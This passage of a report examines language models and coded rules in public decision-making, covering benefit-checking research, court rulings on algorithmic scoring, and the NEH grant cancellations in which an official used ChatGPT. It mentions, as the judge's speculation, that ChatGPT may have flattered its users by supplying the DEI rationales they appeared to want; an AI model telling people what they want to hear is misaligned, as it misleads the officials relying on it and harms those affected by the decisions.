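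The engine got all 225 cases right, but this proves little, because the benchmark's correct answers came from the same coded rules that the engine was running. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. A language model extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied the rule to them. This combination was right 94.8% of the time. On a task about the American rule against hearsay evidence, it scored 96%, compared with 74% to 85% for three models alone. On six tasks the researchers selected at random, most of which involved classifying a single passage, the combination had a statistically clear lead only over GPT-5.4. That model's low scores came largely from the format of the prompt.

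Simpson and colleagues report these weaknesses themselves, and they withdrew an earlier finding that they could not reproduce. Their evidence supports the modest conclusion that coded rules help most where a decision combines several conditions and exceptions, and that they give the same result for the same facts even if the model changes.

### Checking a letter against the statute

Coded rules can also test letters that officials or models have already written. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a checker for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A county has to send a notice explaining the legal basis for each decision, and the checker tests whether the explanation is consistent with the regulations. It works in four stages:

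1. Software extracts terms such as "gross income" and "household size" from the regulations and arranges them in a fixed vocabulary.
2. OpenAI's o1 model translates each provision into a logical rule in that vocabulary, with the citation attached.
3. The same model translates the explanation in the county's notice, and software adds the facts of the case and the outcome.
4. A logic solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, compares the explanation and outcome with the rules. If they conflict, it returns a small set of clashing statements and the provisions they came from.

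In one real case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. Under the coded rule, anyone whose gross income exceeds the limit, here $2,082, is not eligible. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the explanation as it was, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income provision.

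They did the same with 50 cases from the state's register of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The checker classified 97.7% of the original and altered versions correctly, and all its mistakes involved students. It was less accurate at identifying the provisions at issue, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

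This was an easy test, because a competent official would not write that a man's income is too high and therefore approve his claim. Real mistakes are more likely to involve a wrong figure, an overlooked deduction or an outdated limit. The researchers also treated all 50 original notices as sound, so the experiment cannot show whether the checker would catch a bad notice that a county actually sent.

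The checker would probably also approve the letter to the family seeking public housing. Excess assets do bar admission, so the explanation is consistent with the refusal even though it leaves out a ground. To catch the omission, an agency would have to use the same coded rules to test whether the family would be admitted if the cited facts changed. It could run both tests before posting a letter, and have the letter redrafted if it failed either one.

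### Getting the law and the facts into the system

A solver's result is only as reliable as the translation it uses. One rule published by Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla appears to contain a translation error. Under the regulation, a student must meet an exemption to be eligible for food assistance. The coded version leaves out eligibility and requires every student to have an exemption. The solver would therefore treat a student without one as impossible, and would reject even a correct letter refusing that student. Somebody has to read the code to find such an error. Using one model to translate both the regulations and the notices adds another risk, because the model could misread a term the same way in both and the solver would find no conflict.

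Programmers can prove mathematically that software meets its formal specification, but Guintchev and colleagues point out that no proof can show that the specification captures what the legislators meant. Their example is the EU limit on lorry drivers' hours, which allows a driver some longer days each week. A driving period that starts on Sunday and ends on Monday can count towards either week, and the choice may determine whether the driver has broken the law. The regulation defines its terms carefully but leaves this choice to whoever writes the program. A driver who receives a fine and a letter quoting the regulation can only guess which week the software used.

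The system also needs the facts of each case. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish prototype that answers questions about contact with someone who has Covid-19. Coded rules choose what to ask the citizen and reach the conclusion, while a language model only interprets the replies. When asked about living with the infected person, one user typed "No way, it is my neighbor", and the model recorded a "no". The citizen sees how the model interpreted each reply, can correct it, and has to confirm anything the model inferred about other questions.

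The rule engine rejects answers of the wrong type, such as a word where it needs a date, but it cannot detect a misreading that produces an answer of the right type. Suppose the man with the damaged spine types "I managed 200 metres once, before the operation" and the model records a walking distance of 200 metres. The engine would correctly apply the 50-metre condition to a distance he can no longer walk. If he sees the entry on the screen, he can correct it before anyone refuses him, which is quicker than an appeal. Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet tested systematically how often such misreadings happen or how often people notice them, but they plan to do so with invented cases reviewed by caseworkers.

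Software that applies the rules during an application can also warn people in time. The same group is coding a 21-page Danish guideline on grants for students with disabilities. According to page 14, if an applicant ignores a request for more information, the agency will decide using the information it already has, which often means a refusal. Software could show that warning, with the deadline, when the agency makes the request.

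### Where the rules need a human judgement

Many legal conditions are open-textured, meaning that someone has to judge in each case whether a word such as "reasonable" or "credible" applies. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that symbolic rules cannot fully capture these standards, and Guintchev and colleagues exclude discretionary powers from their study.

The San Diego case depended on such a judgement, although the solver's result does not show it. California counties may count only income that is "reasonably anticipated", which means reasonably certain to arrive. The man testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count, and that it might end that month. If the county had considered those payments too uncertain to include, his income would have been $728.11, far below the limit of $2,082. He lost the hearing, perhaps rightly. But the solver took the total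 of $2,678.41 as given and confirmed only that it was over the limit.

The same thing would happen with "severe pain". If an official decided the question herself and entered "no", the rule system would refuse the man for a reason that was true, lawful and easy to trace, and a model could put it into clear English. He would learn that the agency did not accept his pain was severe, but not that the official had relied on the assessor's note and discounted his doctor's letter. He would need her reasons to contest the finding, and the software cannot calculate them. She would have to write them down, and the drafting model would have to include them in the letter.

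A programmer could avoid the need to judge whether pain is severe by defining severe pain as pain for which a doctor has prescribed a strong painkiller. This would make the condition easy to test and every refusal easy to explain. But it would also exclude a man who cannot tolerate the drug, based on a condition the legislature never passed. A court could at least read that rule and strike it down.

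If a language model reads the file and fills in the answer, the decision again depends on the model's judgement, even though a rule engine produces the result. In the LegalBench test, Simpson and colleagues' system made errors in 3% of cases where the rule had several distinct parts, and in 5.4% of cases where the task was mostly a single classification. They explain that on the single-classification tasks the engine merely passes on the model's answer. The engine's record would contain only the entry "severe pain: no", so it would not show any hidden influence on that answer, such as the man's poor spelling.

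Credibility is even harder to separate into fields. An official who doubts the man's claim that he stopped four times may therefore also doubt that he took painkillers that morning. Because each finding affects the others, a program has no list of independent grounds to check. Arunkumar V could calculate recourse exactly because the benefit systems had at most ten facts, each with a few possible values, and the largest produced 3,456 combinations. An official deciding whether to believe someone, however, draws on the whole file and perhaps an interview. If she doesn't believe him, the most useful things she can put in the letter are the statements she rejected and the evidence that led her to do so.

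## Court rulings on rule-based and statistical systems

Officials used software to set benefits, rate employees and pick out suspected fraudsters long before they had language models, and some of the people affected went to court. The software ranged from a spreadsheet that added and subtracted numbers to statistical models that private companies kept secret. Judges had to decide what people need to see to challenge these systems. An agency that adopts a preference-tuned model can expect judges to ask it for similar information.

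### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in institutions, through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Software sets each person's yearly budget. In 2011 many budgets fell, some by 42%, according to the complaint published by the recipients' lawyers at ACLU of Idaho (2019), a civil liberties group. The state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" until an injunction forced it to disclose its formulas, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

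The formula turned out to be simple. The US District Court for the District of Idaho explained in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) that an assessor visited each recipient and ticked boxes about needs such as feeding, toileting and nursing, and the software assigned a dollar amount to each answer. For one woman, K.C., the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the form to calculate her budget.

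The court could therefore see every factor and its exact weight. Recipients got a copy of their calculation, but no explanation of why the total had fallen since the year before. In a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Judge Lynn Winmill objected that recipients learned only that "several factors may have affected" their budgets, not which ones had. The state tried again with a form on which assessors could tick a box to show they had "observed or verified" a change. Winmill rejected that too, because if an assessor had relied on someone else's remark that a man could now dress himself, the man would not know what to dispute.

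The formula was also unreliable. The state started with 3,512 past records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. One remaining record listed a single person's budget as $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records. State staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of recipients too little, but nobody had checked how many people this affected. The state had once let staff review budgets by hand, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so 62% is not the formula's overall error rate, but it shows how much recipients lost when the state abolished these reviews.

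The remaining appeal was weak. A manager could increase a budget only for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the agency had defined, and gave no reasons for refusing. A hearing officer could send the case back to the agency but could not change the budget. The state barred recipients from using the scoring booklet at the hearing because a publisher held the copyright, so they could not prove that the assessor had added up their scores wrongly. Almost 39% of recipients had no legal guardian to help them.

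Winmill held that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. He ordered the state to define "health and safety", find each recipient a competent helper, let recipients use the booklet, and improve and regularly test the formula. The court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) followed a settlement under which anyone could inspect and copy the state's budget methods.

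### The manual that Idaho could not disclose

Idaho then chose a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, which ACLU of Idaho says 20 other states and Washington, D.C. were using. An assessor and the recipient discuss 49 activities and rate how much support the recipient needs with each. The state also proposed a far better notice, which would give recipients every rating, the key to the ratings, the services the state assumed they would use and the price of each.

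Their lawyers also wanted the manual that tells assessors how to choose a rating. For an item such as "interacting with community members", only the manual lists what the assessor should take into account. The publisher refused to let any recipient see it, and the state asked the court to keep it from them. The court declined to do so in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), reasoning that a recipient cannot show that the assessor departed from the instructions without reading them. Even if he has all his ratings, the assessment "remains a black box". The court did not require the state to send everyone the manual, but held that a person who receives a notice reducing his budget may need some or all of it. It suggested that the state could instead pay for independent assessors with access to the manual.

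The publisher stopped working with Idaho, which had to start looking for a new system. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the court held the state in contempt for delaying the whole project without the court's permission. The contempt finding did not cover the choice of scale. A working group that included the recipients' own lawyers had examined the scale beforehand, and nobody had thought to ask about the manual. Winmill, who had presided over the case for more than 13 years, remarked that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

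By November 2025, almost a decade after a court examined the formula, found its faults and ruled against it, Idaho still had no new system. According to News From The States, some legislators argued in 2026 for cutting $21.8 million from payments to care providers, because the legislature had raised those payments partly to prepare for new software that was still missing. The lawsuit did protect recipients' money, since they could return to their earlier budgets if those were higher.

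A developer's published principles are too general to serve as such a manual for a language model, but an agency could write its own instructions on weighing evidence and put them in the prompt. The man with the damaged spine could then read those instructions and argue that the model had ignored one, which is roughly what the Idaho recipients wanted to do.

### Arkansas and the missing public notice

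Arkansas also used software to decide how much help disabled people got at home. Nurses had previously set the hours, up to 48 or 56 a week depending on the programme, but in 2016 the state replaced their discretion with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool. Objectivity was a reasonable aim, because two nurses might give the same person different hours.

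Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, banned the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of it before adopting the rules, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). He did not decide whether the cuts were fair or whether the software sorted people correctly.

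A legislative committee approved an emergency rule to restore the algorithm that same week. The department argued that it could not run the programme any other way, and reported 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue assessments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Judge Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that order. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have got round the ban by "running to the legislature". The department later adopted the rule through the full procedure, and in January 2019 it moved to a different method.

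The recipients won on the question of legal authority, but this helped them only temporarily, because the state could fix the fault by announcing the same algorithm correctly. Still, the procedure gave the public a specific proposal to object to. If an agency used a tuned model to set care hours, it could publish its prompt for comment, but the hours would also depend on the developer's training. A new version of the model might give many people fewer hours even if the published text stayed the same. Griffen's reasoning suggests that a court could treat the new version as a new rule, at least if the effect were large, though he did not rule on such a case.

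### Teachers' secret scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results. For some of that time, the estimate made up half of a teacher's appraisal. SAS, a private software company, calculated the estimate and kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made a low score an official ground for not renewing a contract.

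Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their results and a list of the pupils attributed to them. Neither they nor the court could check the arithmetic. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that even the teachers' expert, who had much more access to the computer code than any teacher, failed to reproduce the scores. The district never audited what SAS sent it. It also refused to recalculate a score that turned out to be wrong, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district and everyone else's scores might change. The boundaries between ratings were sharp, so a teacher who scored −1.99 got a better rating than one who scored −2.01.

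The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a drug test. The controllers knew how the laboratory worked and could question its director, but an appeals court ruled in their favour because the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so they could not have them retested. Houston's teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The judge wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency must drop the policy, but he did not order SAS to disclose its secrets.

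This decision let the claim go to trial without finally deciding whether the district had broken the law. The district won on everything else. The Constitution allows a public employer to use a blunt measure if it has some rational connection to its aim, and the judge found that test scores met this low standard. He also rejected the argument that the system was too vague. The two sides then settled. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while teachers could not independently check them.

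An agency that rents a language model is in much the same position as Houston, since the developer controls the weights and an applicant cannot examine them. If the agency uses an open model instead, the applicant's expert could run the same file through the same version, which would largely meet the teachers' complaint. The judge in Houston defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method from the right data, so a wrong pupil list or a programming mistake would make a score inaccurate. A tuned model, however, has no separate written method for weighing a disability claim, so an expert who reruns the file and gets the same refusal has confirmed only that the agency reported the output honestly.

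### A score with a warning attached

Wisconsin's highest court had accepted a score produced by a secret method the year before. Before Eric Loomis was sentenced, officials added to his file a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. It rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The tool compares information about a person with data on a similar group, and does not estimate how likely that particular person is to reoffend. Loomis could read his scores and check the answers the tool used, but he could not find out how it weighed them, because its maker treated that as a trade secret. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the court did not know either.

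In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a sentencing court may consider a COMPAS risk score "if used properly". The sentencing court must not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score must not determine the outcome. Loomis lost because the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court also required every report containing such a score to carry a written warning that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it rated members of minorities as high risk too often. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) noted that the court cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS.

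Loomis and the Houston teachers had similar complaints, but the outcomes differed largely because of how much the score mattered. The Texas judge described COMPAS as a "non-determinative factor", and he did not believe that a hearing officer in Houston could freely disregard a score by which the district defined bad teaching. The distinction is sensible in principle, but in practice it depends on a judge's account of his own reasoning. Such an account can be sincere and still wrong, as it was for the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them. A judge who has read "high risk" cannot easily work out what sentence he would have chosen without it.

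A public body could easily copy the Wisconsin solution by warning officials that a model's draft may contain errors and must not determine the decision. The warning might make careful officials more careful, but it would not give the applicant anything to contest. Loomis received a full list of the answers behind his score, so he had more information to use in a challenge than most people who get a letter drafted by a model.

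### The Dutch fraud system

European courts have been less willing to accept secrecy from the state. In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI linked different public bodies' records on taxes, benefits, work, housing, debts and other matters. It compared these records with a risk model to list people whom officials might investigate for fraud. The state did not tell people they were on the list. It also refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt their behaviour.

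Civil rights groups challenged SyRI in the District Court of The Hague, which ruled in February 2020. The groups argued that SyRI used data mining and self-learning methods, while the state described a much simpler comparison of facts. The court could not tell who was right, because the state had not shown it the model. It accepted that fighting fraud was an important aim, but held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that the law gave people no way to check how the system had reached its results or to defend themselves against a wrong one, and contained too few safeguards against bias against the poor neighbourhoods where officials had used it. The government did not appeal.

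The Hague court was reviewing a statute, so the secrecy counted against the whole system, and no individual had to prove that it had misjudged them. This matters for a tuned model, whose errors in an individual case can be very hard to prove. But the ruling does not forbid complicated software. A state would have answered much of the criticism if it had let independent experts examine and test a model and told people when it had flagged them.

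### France's limit on algorithms that revise their own rules

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect, considered a law allowing public bodies to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). Opposition senators had challenged the law, partly because they feared that officials would lose control of systems that learn. The Council examined only the text of the law, not any particular system.

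The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The public body must state in its decision that an algorithm produced it, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. The body may not rely on the algorithm alone if disclosing those characteristics would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. If the person appeals to the body, it may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The body must also have enough control over the system to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The Council concluded that a public body cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

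When an algorithm has contributed to a decision about a person, French regulations entitle that person, on request, to know how far it contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, what operations it performed, and its parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting in that person's case. Idaho could have given K.C. all of this information on one page.

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it, and the model does not learn permanently from the files it then processes. Read literally, the French ban does not cover such a model, because the model does not revise its rules. An agency could choose a version, test it on old files, approve it and say that the model has not changed since.

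But the Council derived the ban from the duty to explain, and freezing a model does not make it any easier to explain. An agency that could not say how the model had treated the man's short, badly spelled form would breach that duty even if the weights had not changed in years. On the better reading, a frozen model passes the narrow ban but probably fails the wider condition, at least when it decides alone and by judgement rather than by a calculation the agency can show. In any case, the man's file would be full of health data, which would rule out a decision by algorithm alone.

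Some models in use can change their behaviour while appearing fixed. Simpson and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.6 change its answers within about a month, under the same name and with the same prompt. If the developer had changed the system, a person revised it rather than the algorithm revising itself, but the agency had no more control than if the algorithm had done so. A tool can also save notes on past cases and retrieve them for new ones. These notes gradually change how the tool treats applicants even though the model's weights stay frozen, and a French court could reasonably regard that as a system revising its own rules.

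### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. People subject to such decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Articles 13 to 15. These rights apply to public bodies as well as companies, although the two leading judgments of the EU Court of Justice concern private credit-scoring firms.

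The German firm SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it told her the score and the broad outline of its method, but not which information it had used or how much weight each item carried, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse the loan.

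In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score produced by the German agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the loan applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA said it made no decision and the bank, which did, lacked the information that SCHUFA held. The Court ruled only on the question of law, without examining the scoring formula, and left the German court to determine how much the bank had relied on the score.

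The Court's reasoning could apply to a benefits office. If officials sign nearly every refusal that a model recommends, an applicant can argue that the recommendation is already the decision and that the signature does not remove their rights. The argument is strongest when an outside company runs the model and the agency cannot explain the result, which is the problem that concerned the Court. It is weaker when an official has checked the file and the model only suggested wording. An agency would need figures on how often its officials reject recommendations, but a low rate would be ambiguous, because officials would also rarely reject the recommendations of a very accurate model.

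### What "meaningful information" requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet resisted orders to explain the assessment. The Austrian court that later heard the case noted that the assessment contradicted the information the firm did provide, which suggested that her credit was good.

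The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. National law cannot automatically exclude everything a firm calls secret.

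The word "actually" matters for language models because a fluent explanation that does not report what produced the result would fall short of this standard, even if it fits the law. That puts the Court closer to those who insist on real reasons than to those who would judge only the text of an explanation. But the ruling interprets a right to information about data processing, which is separate from an administrative duty to give reasons. A public body might satisfy the GDPR and still give a legally inadequate reason, or the other way round.

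The Court's suggestion about different data also matches the rerun experiments. An agency could tell the man how much less often its model refuses his form when the spelling is corrected. This would explain what went wrong at least as clearly as any formula could. But he would learn this only if someone had thought to test spelling, and an agency has little incentive to look for embarrassing influences on its decisions.

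### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then clearly explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the systems concerned, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

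This right restores some of the protection that a person can lose under Article 22 when an official signs the decision. The man would not have to prove that the official had signed without thinking. But the right is less demanding than the one in the Austrian case, because an agency could describe the model's role as "drafted a recommendation" and repeat the findings from its letter. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A tool that only improves the wording of a decision an official has already made may not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory uses unless the system profiles people.

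The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86 to apply. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules on Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that classifies and regulates those systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its wording the right has applied since August 2026. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect, but a cautious agency would answer requests now.

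### Factors, weights and a way to find errors

Judges in these cases repeatedly focused on what the system took into account, how much each item counted, and how the person could discover a mistake. A preference-tuned model can write an answer to any of these questions within seconds, but it is difficult to find out whether the answer is true.

An agency can say exactly what it gave the model, and this is worth disclosing because the person affected may spot a document that belongs to someone else. The agency cannot rely on the model to identify which items mattered, because the models Pawar and colleagues tested often failed to do so. Idaho's assessors did not have this problem, because a box with no dollar value assigned to it could not affect the budget.

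The weight given to each factor is even harder to identify. K.C.'s living situation added $8,881.87, and a lawyer could ask whether that figure was too low for everybody in the same situation. A tuned model has no comparable figure for a doctor's letter. Rerunning the model can estimate how much the letter matters in one file, but the estimate may not hold in the next, where the same letter might confirm or contradict other evidence. An agency could therefore satisfy the Court of Justice's suggestion in an individual case and still be unable to tell a court its general policy on doctors' letters.

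How easily an applicant can challenge an error depends on the kind of error. A misread walking distance is as easy to correct as a wrong test score, provided that the decision letter states the distance. A bad judgement about "severe pain" is harder to challenge because there is no manual or method to compare it with. The applicant has to argue from the statute and the evidence, as he would against a human official.

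Regular testing, which Winmill ordered in Idaho, is the requirement a public body could most easily meet with a tuned model. Experienced officials could decide a sample of files without seeing the model's answers. The body could then compare the results every few months and publish how often the model refused people the officials would have approved. Idaho never did this, although its formula was simple enough to fit on a spreadsheet and its staff already suspected that hundreds of people were getting too little.

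## Court rulings on officials' use of language models

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, museums and other humanities organisations. The grants, worth more than $100 million, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. An official had used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling many of them. Grant holders, three scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful. She could describe how the model was used in unusual detail because the claimants had obtained the prompt, the answers and sworn testimony from the officials.

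### The question put to ChatGPT

By statute, the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) awards its larger grants only after expert review and a recommendation from a council of private citizens. The agency rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, after recipients broke the terms. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection with DEI and related subjects.

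The cost-cutting unit DOGE then sent in Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties who had never worked in government or assessed a humanities project. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". Neither man read the grant applications. Fox gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

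Some of ChatGPT's answers were absurd. It answered yes for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also answered yes for digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, because sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. For a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, it wrote a one-sentence summary and added "#DEI".

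McMahon thought it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and had supplied them. Experiments on flattery make this plausible, but she was speculating, and her opinion describes no test of the idea. The prompt's wording could explain many of the answers on its own, because it asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, and almost any project about people and their past has some relation to inclusion. ChatGPT also answered no to some descriptions. Rerunning the descriptions with a more neutral question, such as whether promoting DEI was the project's main purpose, could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the opinion does not identify which version of ChatGPT Fox used.

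ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war, because the programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The comparison resembles experiments in which researchers change a single detail in a file, but it is not controlled, because the projects differed in other ways too. Even so, ChatGPT gave the recognition of Chinese American veterans as its reason for answering yes.

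Fox had also used an explicit rule. Before he first met the NEH's leaders, he searched the grant descriptions for a list of words that he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The list was cruder than ChatGPT and plainly discriminatory, which made it easy to attack. The judge could quickly see which word had flagged which grant, but she had to work through hundreds of ChatGPT's answers to infer what it had treated as DEI.

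### The letters and the spreadsheets

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. He could see that some were weak, though. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no connection with DEI, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

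The reasons given to recipients were different. DOGE drafted a form letter addressed to "NEH Grantee", typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent it from an address outside the agency. The version that McMahon reproduced told every recipient that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It did not identify any term that the recipient had broken, and it mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The foundation restoring the house in Albany could not reply that Dutch settlers had nothing to do with DEI, because the letter did not indicate that anyone had connected the project to DEI.

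The rationales in the spreadsheets may have had little effect on which grants were cancelled. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, so roughly 400 were cancelled without that mark. McDonald testified that the aim was to have "a clean slate" as far as possible. Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could stay on the list to keep, so being classified as DEI by ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, but avoiding that classification gave little protection. Even if the foundation had seen its rationale and refuted it, it would probably still have lost the money.

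### Whose classification was it?

In its defence, the government suggested that any classification of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon dismissed this argument, adding that lawyers who file invented citations could make the same excuse but that most have the sense not to. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the classifications were therefore the government's own.

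Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step, which suggests that he reviewed them. But neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He defended particular rationales when lawyers questioned him about them.

The ruling makes it hard for an American agency to blame a model for a decision the agency adopts. An official's ignorance of the model also weakens the agency's case, because McMahon held it against the government that Fox did not define DEI or guard against racial discrimination in the answers. Her reasoning did not rely on how OpenAI trained the model. Because she found no meaningful checking, she did not have to decide how carefully an official must check a model's draft before its reasons become the official's own.

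### What the court decided and what it left open

McMahon gave three grounds for her ruling:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials penalised grant holders for views they associated with DEI, and for a perceived association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria.
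- DOGE had no authority from Congress to select or cancel NEH grants.

The third ground would have applied even if Fox had read every application in full. ChatGPT's answers mattered most to the second ground, because hundreds of them were based only on a protected characteristic. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War. ChatGPT called the film DEI because it explored an event that had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed under oath, explaining that the film was "focused on a singular race".

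An official who meant to discriminate would rarely say so in writing hundreds of times, and the models in the loan experiments usually left religion out of the reasons they gave. ChatGPT cited race openly because Fox had practically asked it to.

The claimants had also argued under the APA that the cancellations were arbitrary, the claim that concerns the quality of an agency's reasons. In July 2025 McMahon thought part of this claim likely to succeed. But the Supreme Court indicated in two emergency orders that year that some APA challenges to cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court for money claims against the government. The Authors Guild and the grant holders suing with it acknowledged that these orders appeared to rule out their APA claim before McMahon, but preserved it for appeal. She did not decide the claim because the claimants had won the same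 relief on other grounds.

McMahon is therefore not a precedent on whether reasons written by a language model satisfy a duty to give reasons. A man refused a disability benefit under a neutral rule about walking distance has no free speech claim, and the official who refused him probably had the authority to do so. He would have to argue that the model-written reasons did not satisfy the duty, and the court did not decide that question.

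The judge declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify every recipient, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. The order covered the whole class of recipients, so no recipient had to prove separately that ChatGPT had misjudged their project. It did not require the government to pay the money immediately.

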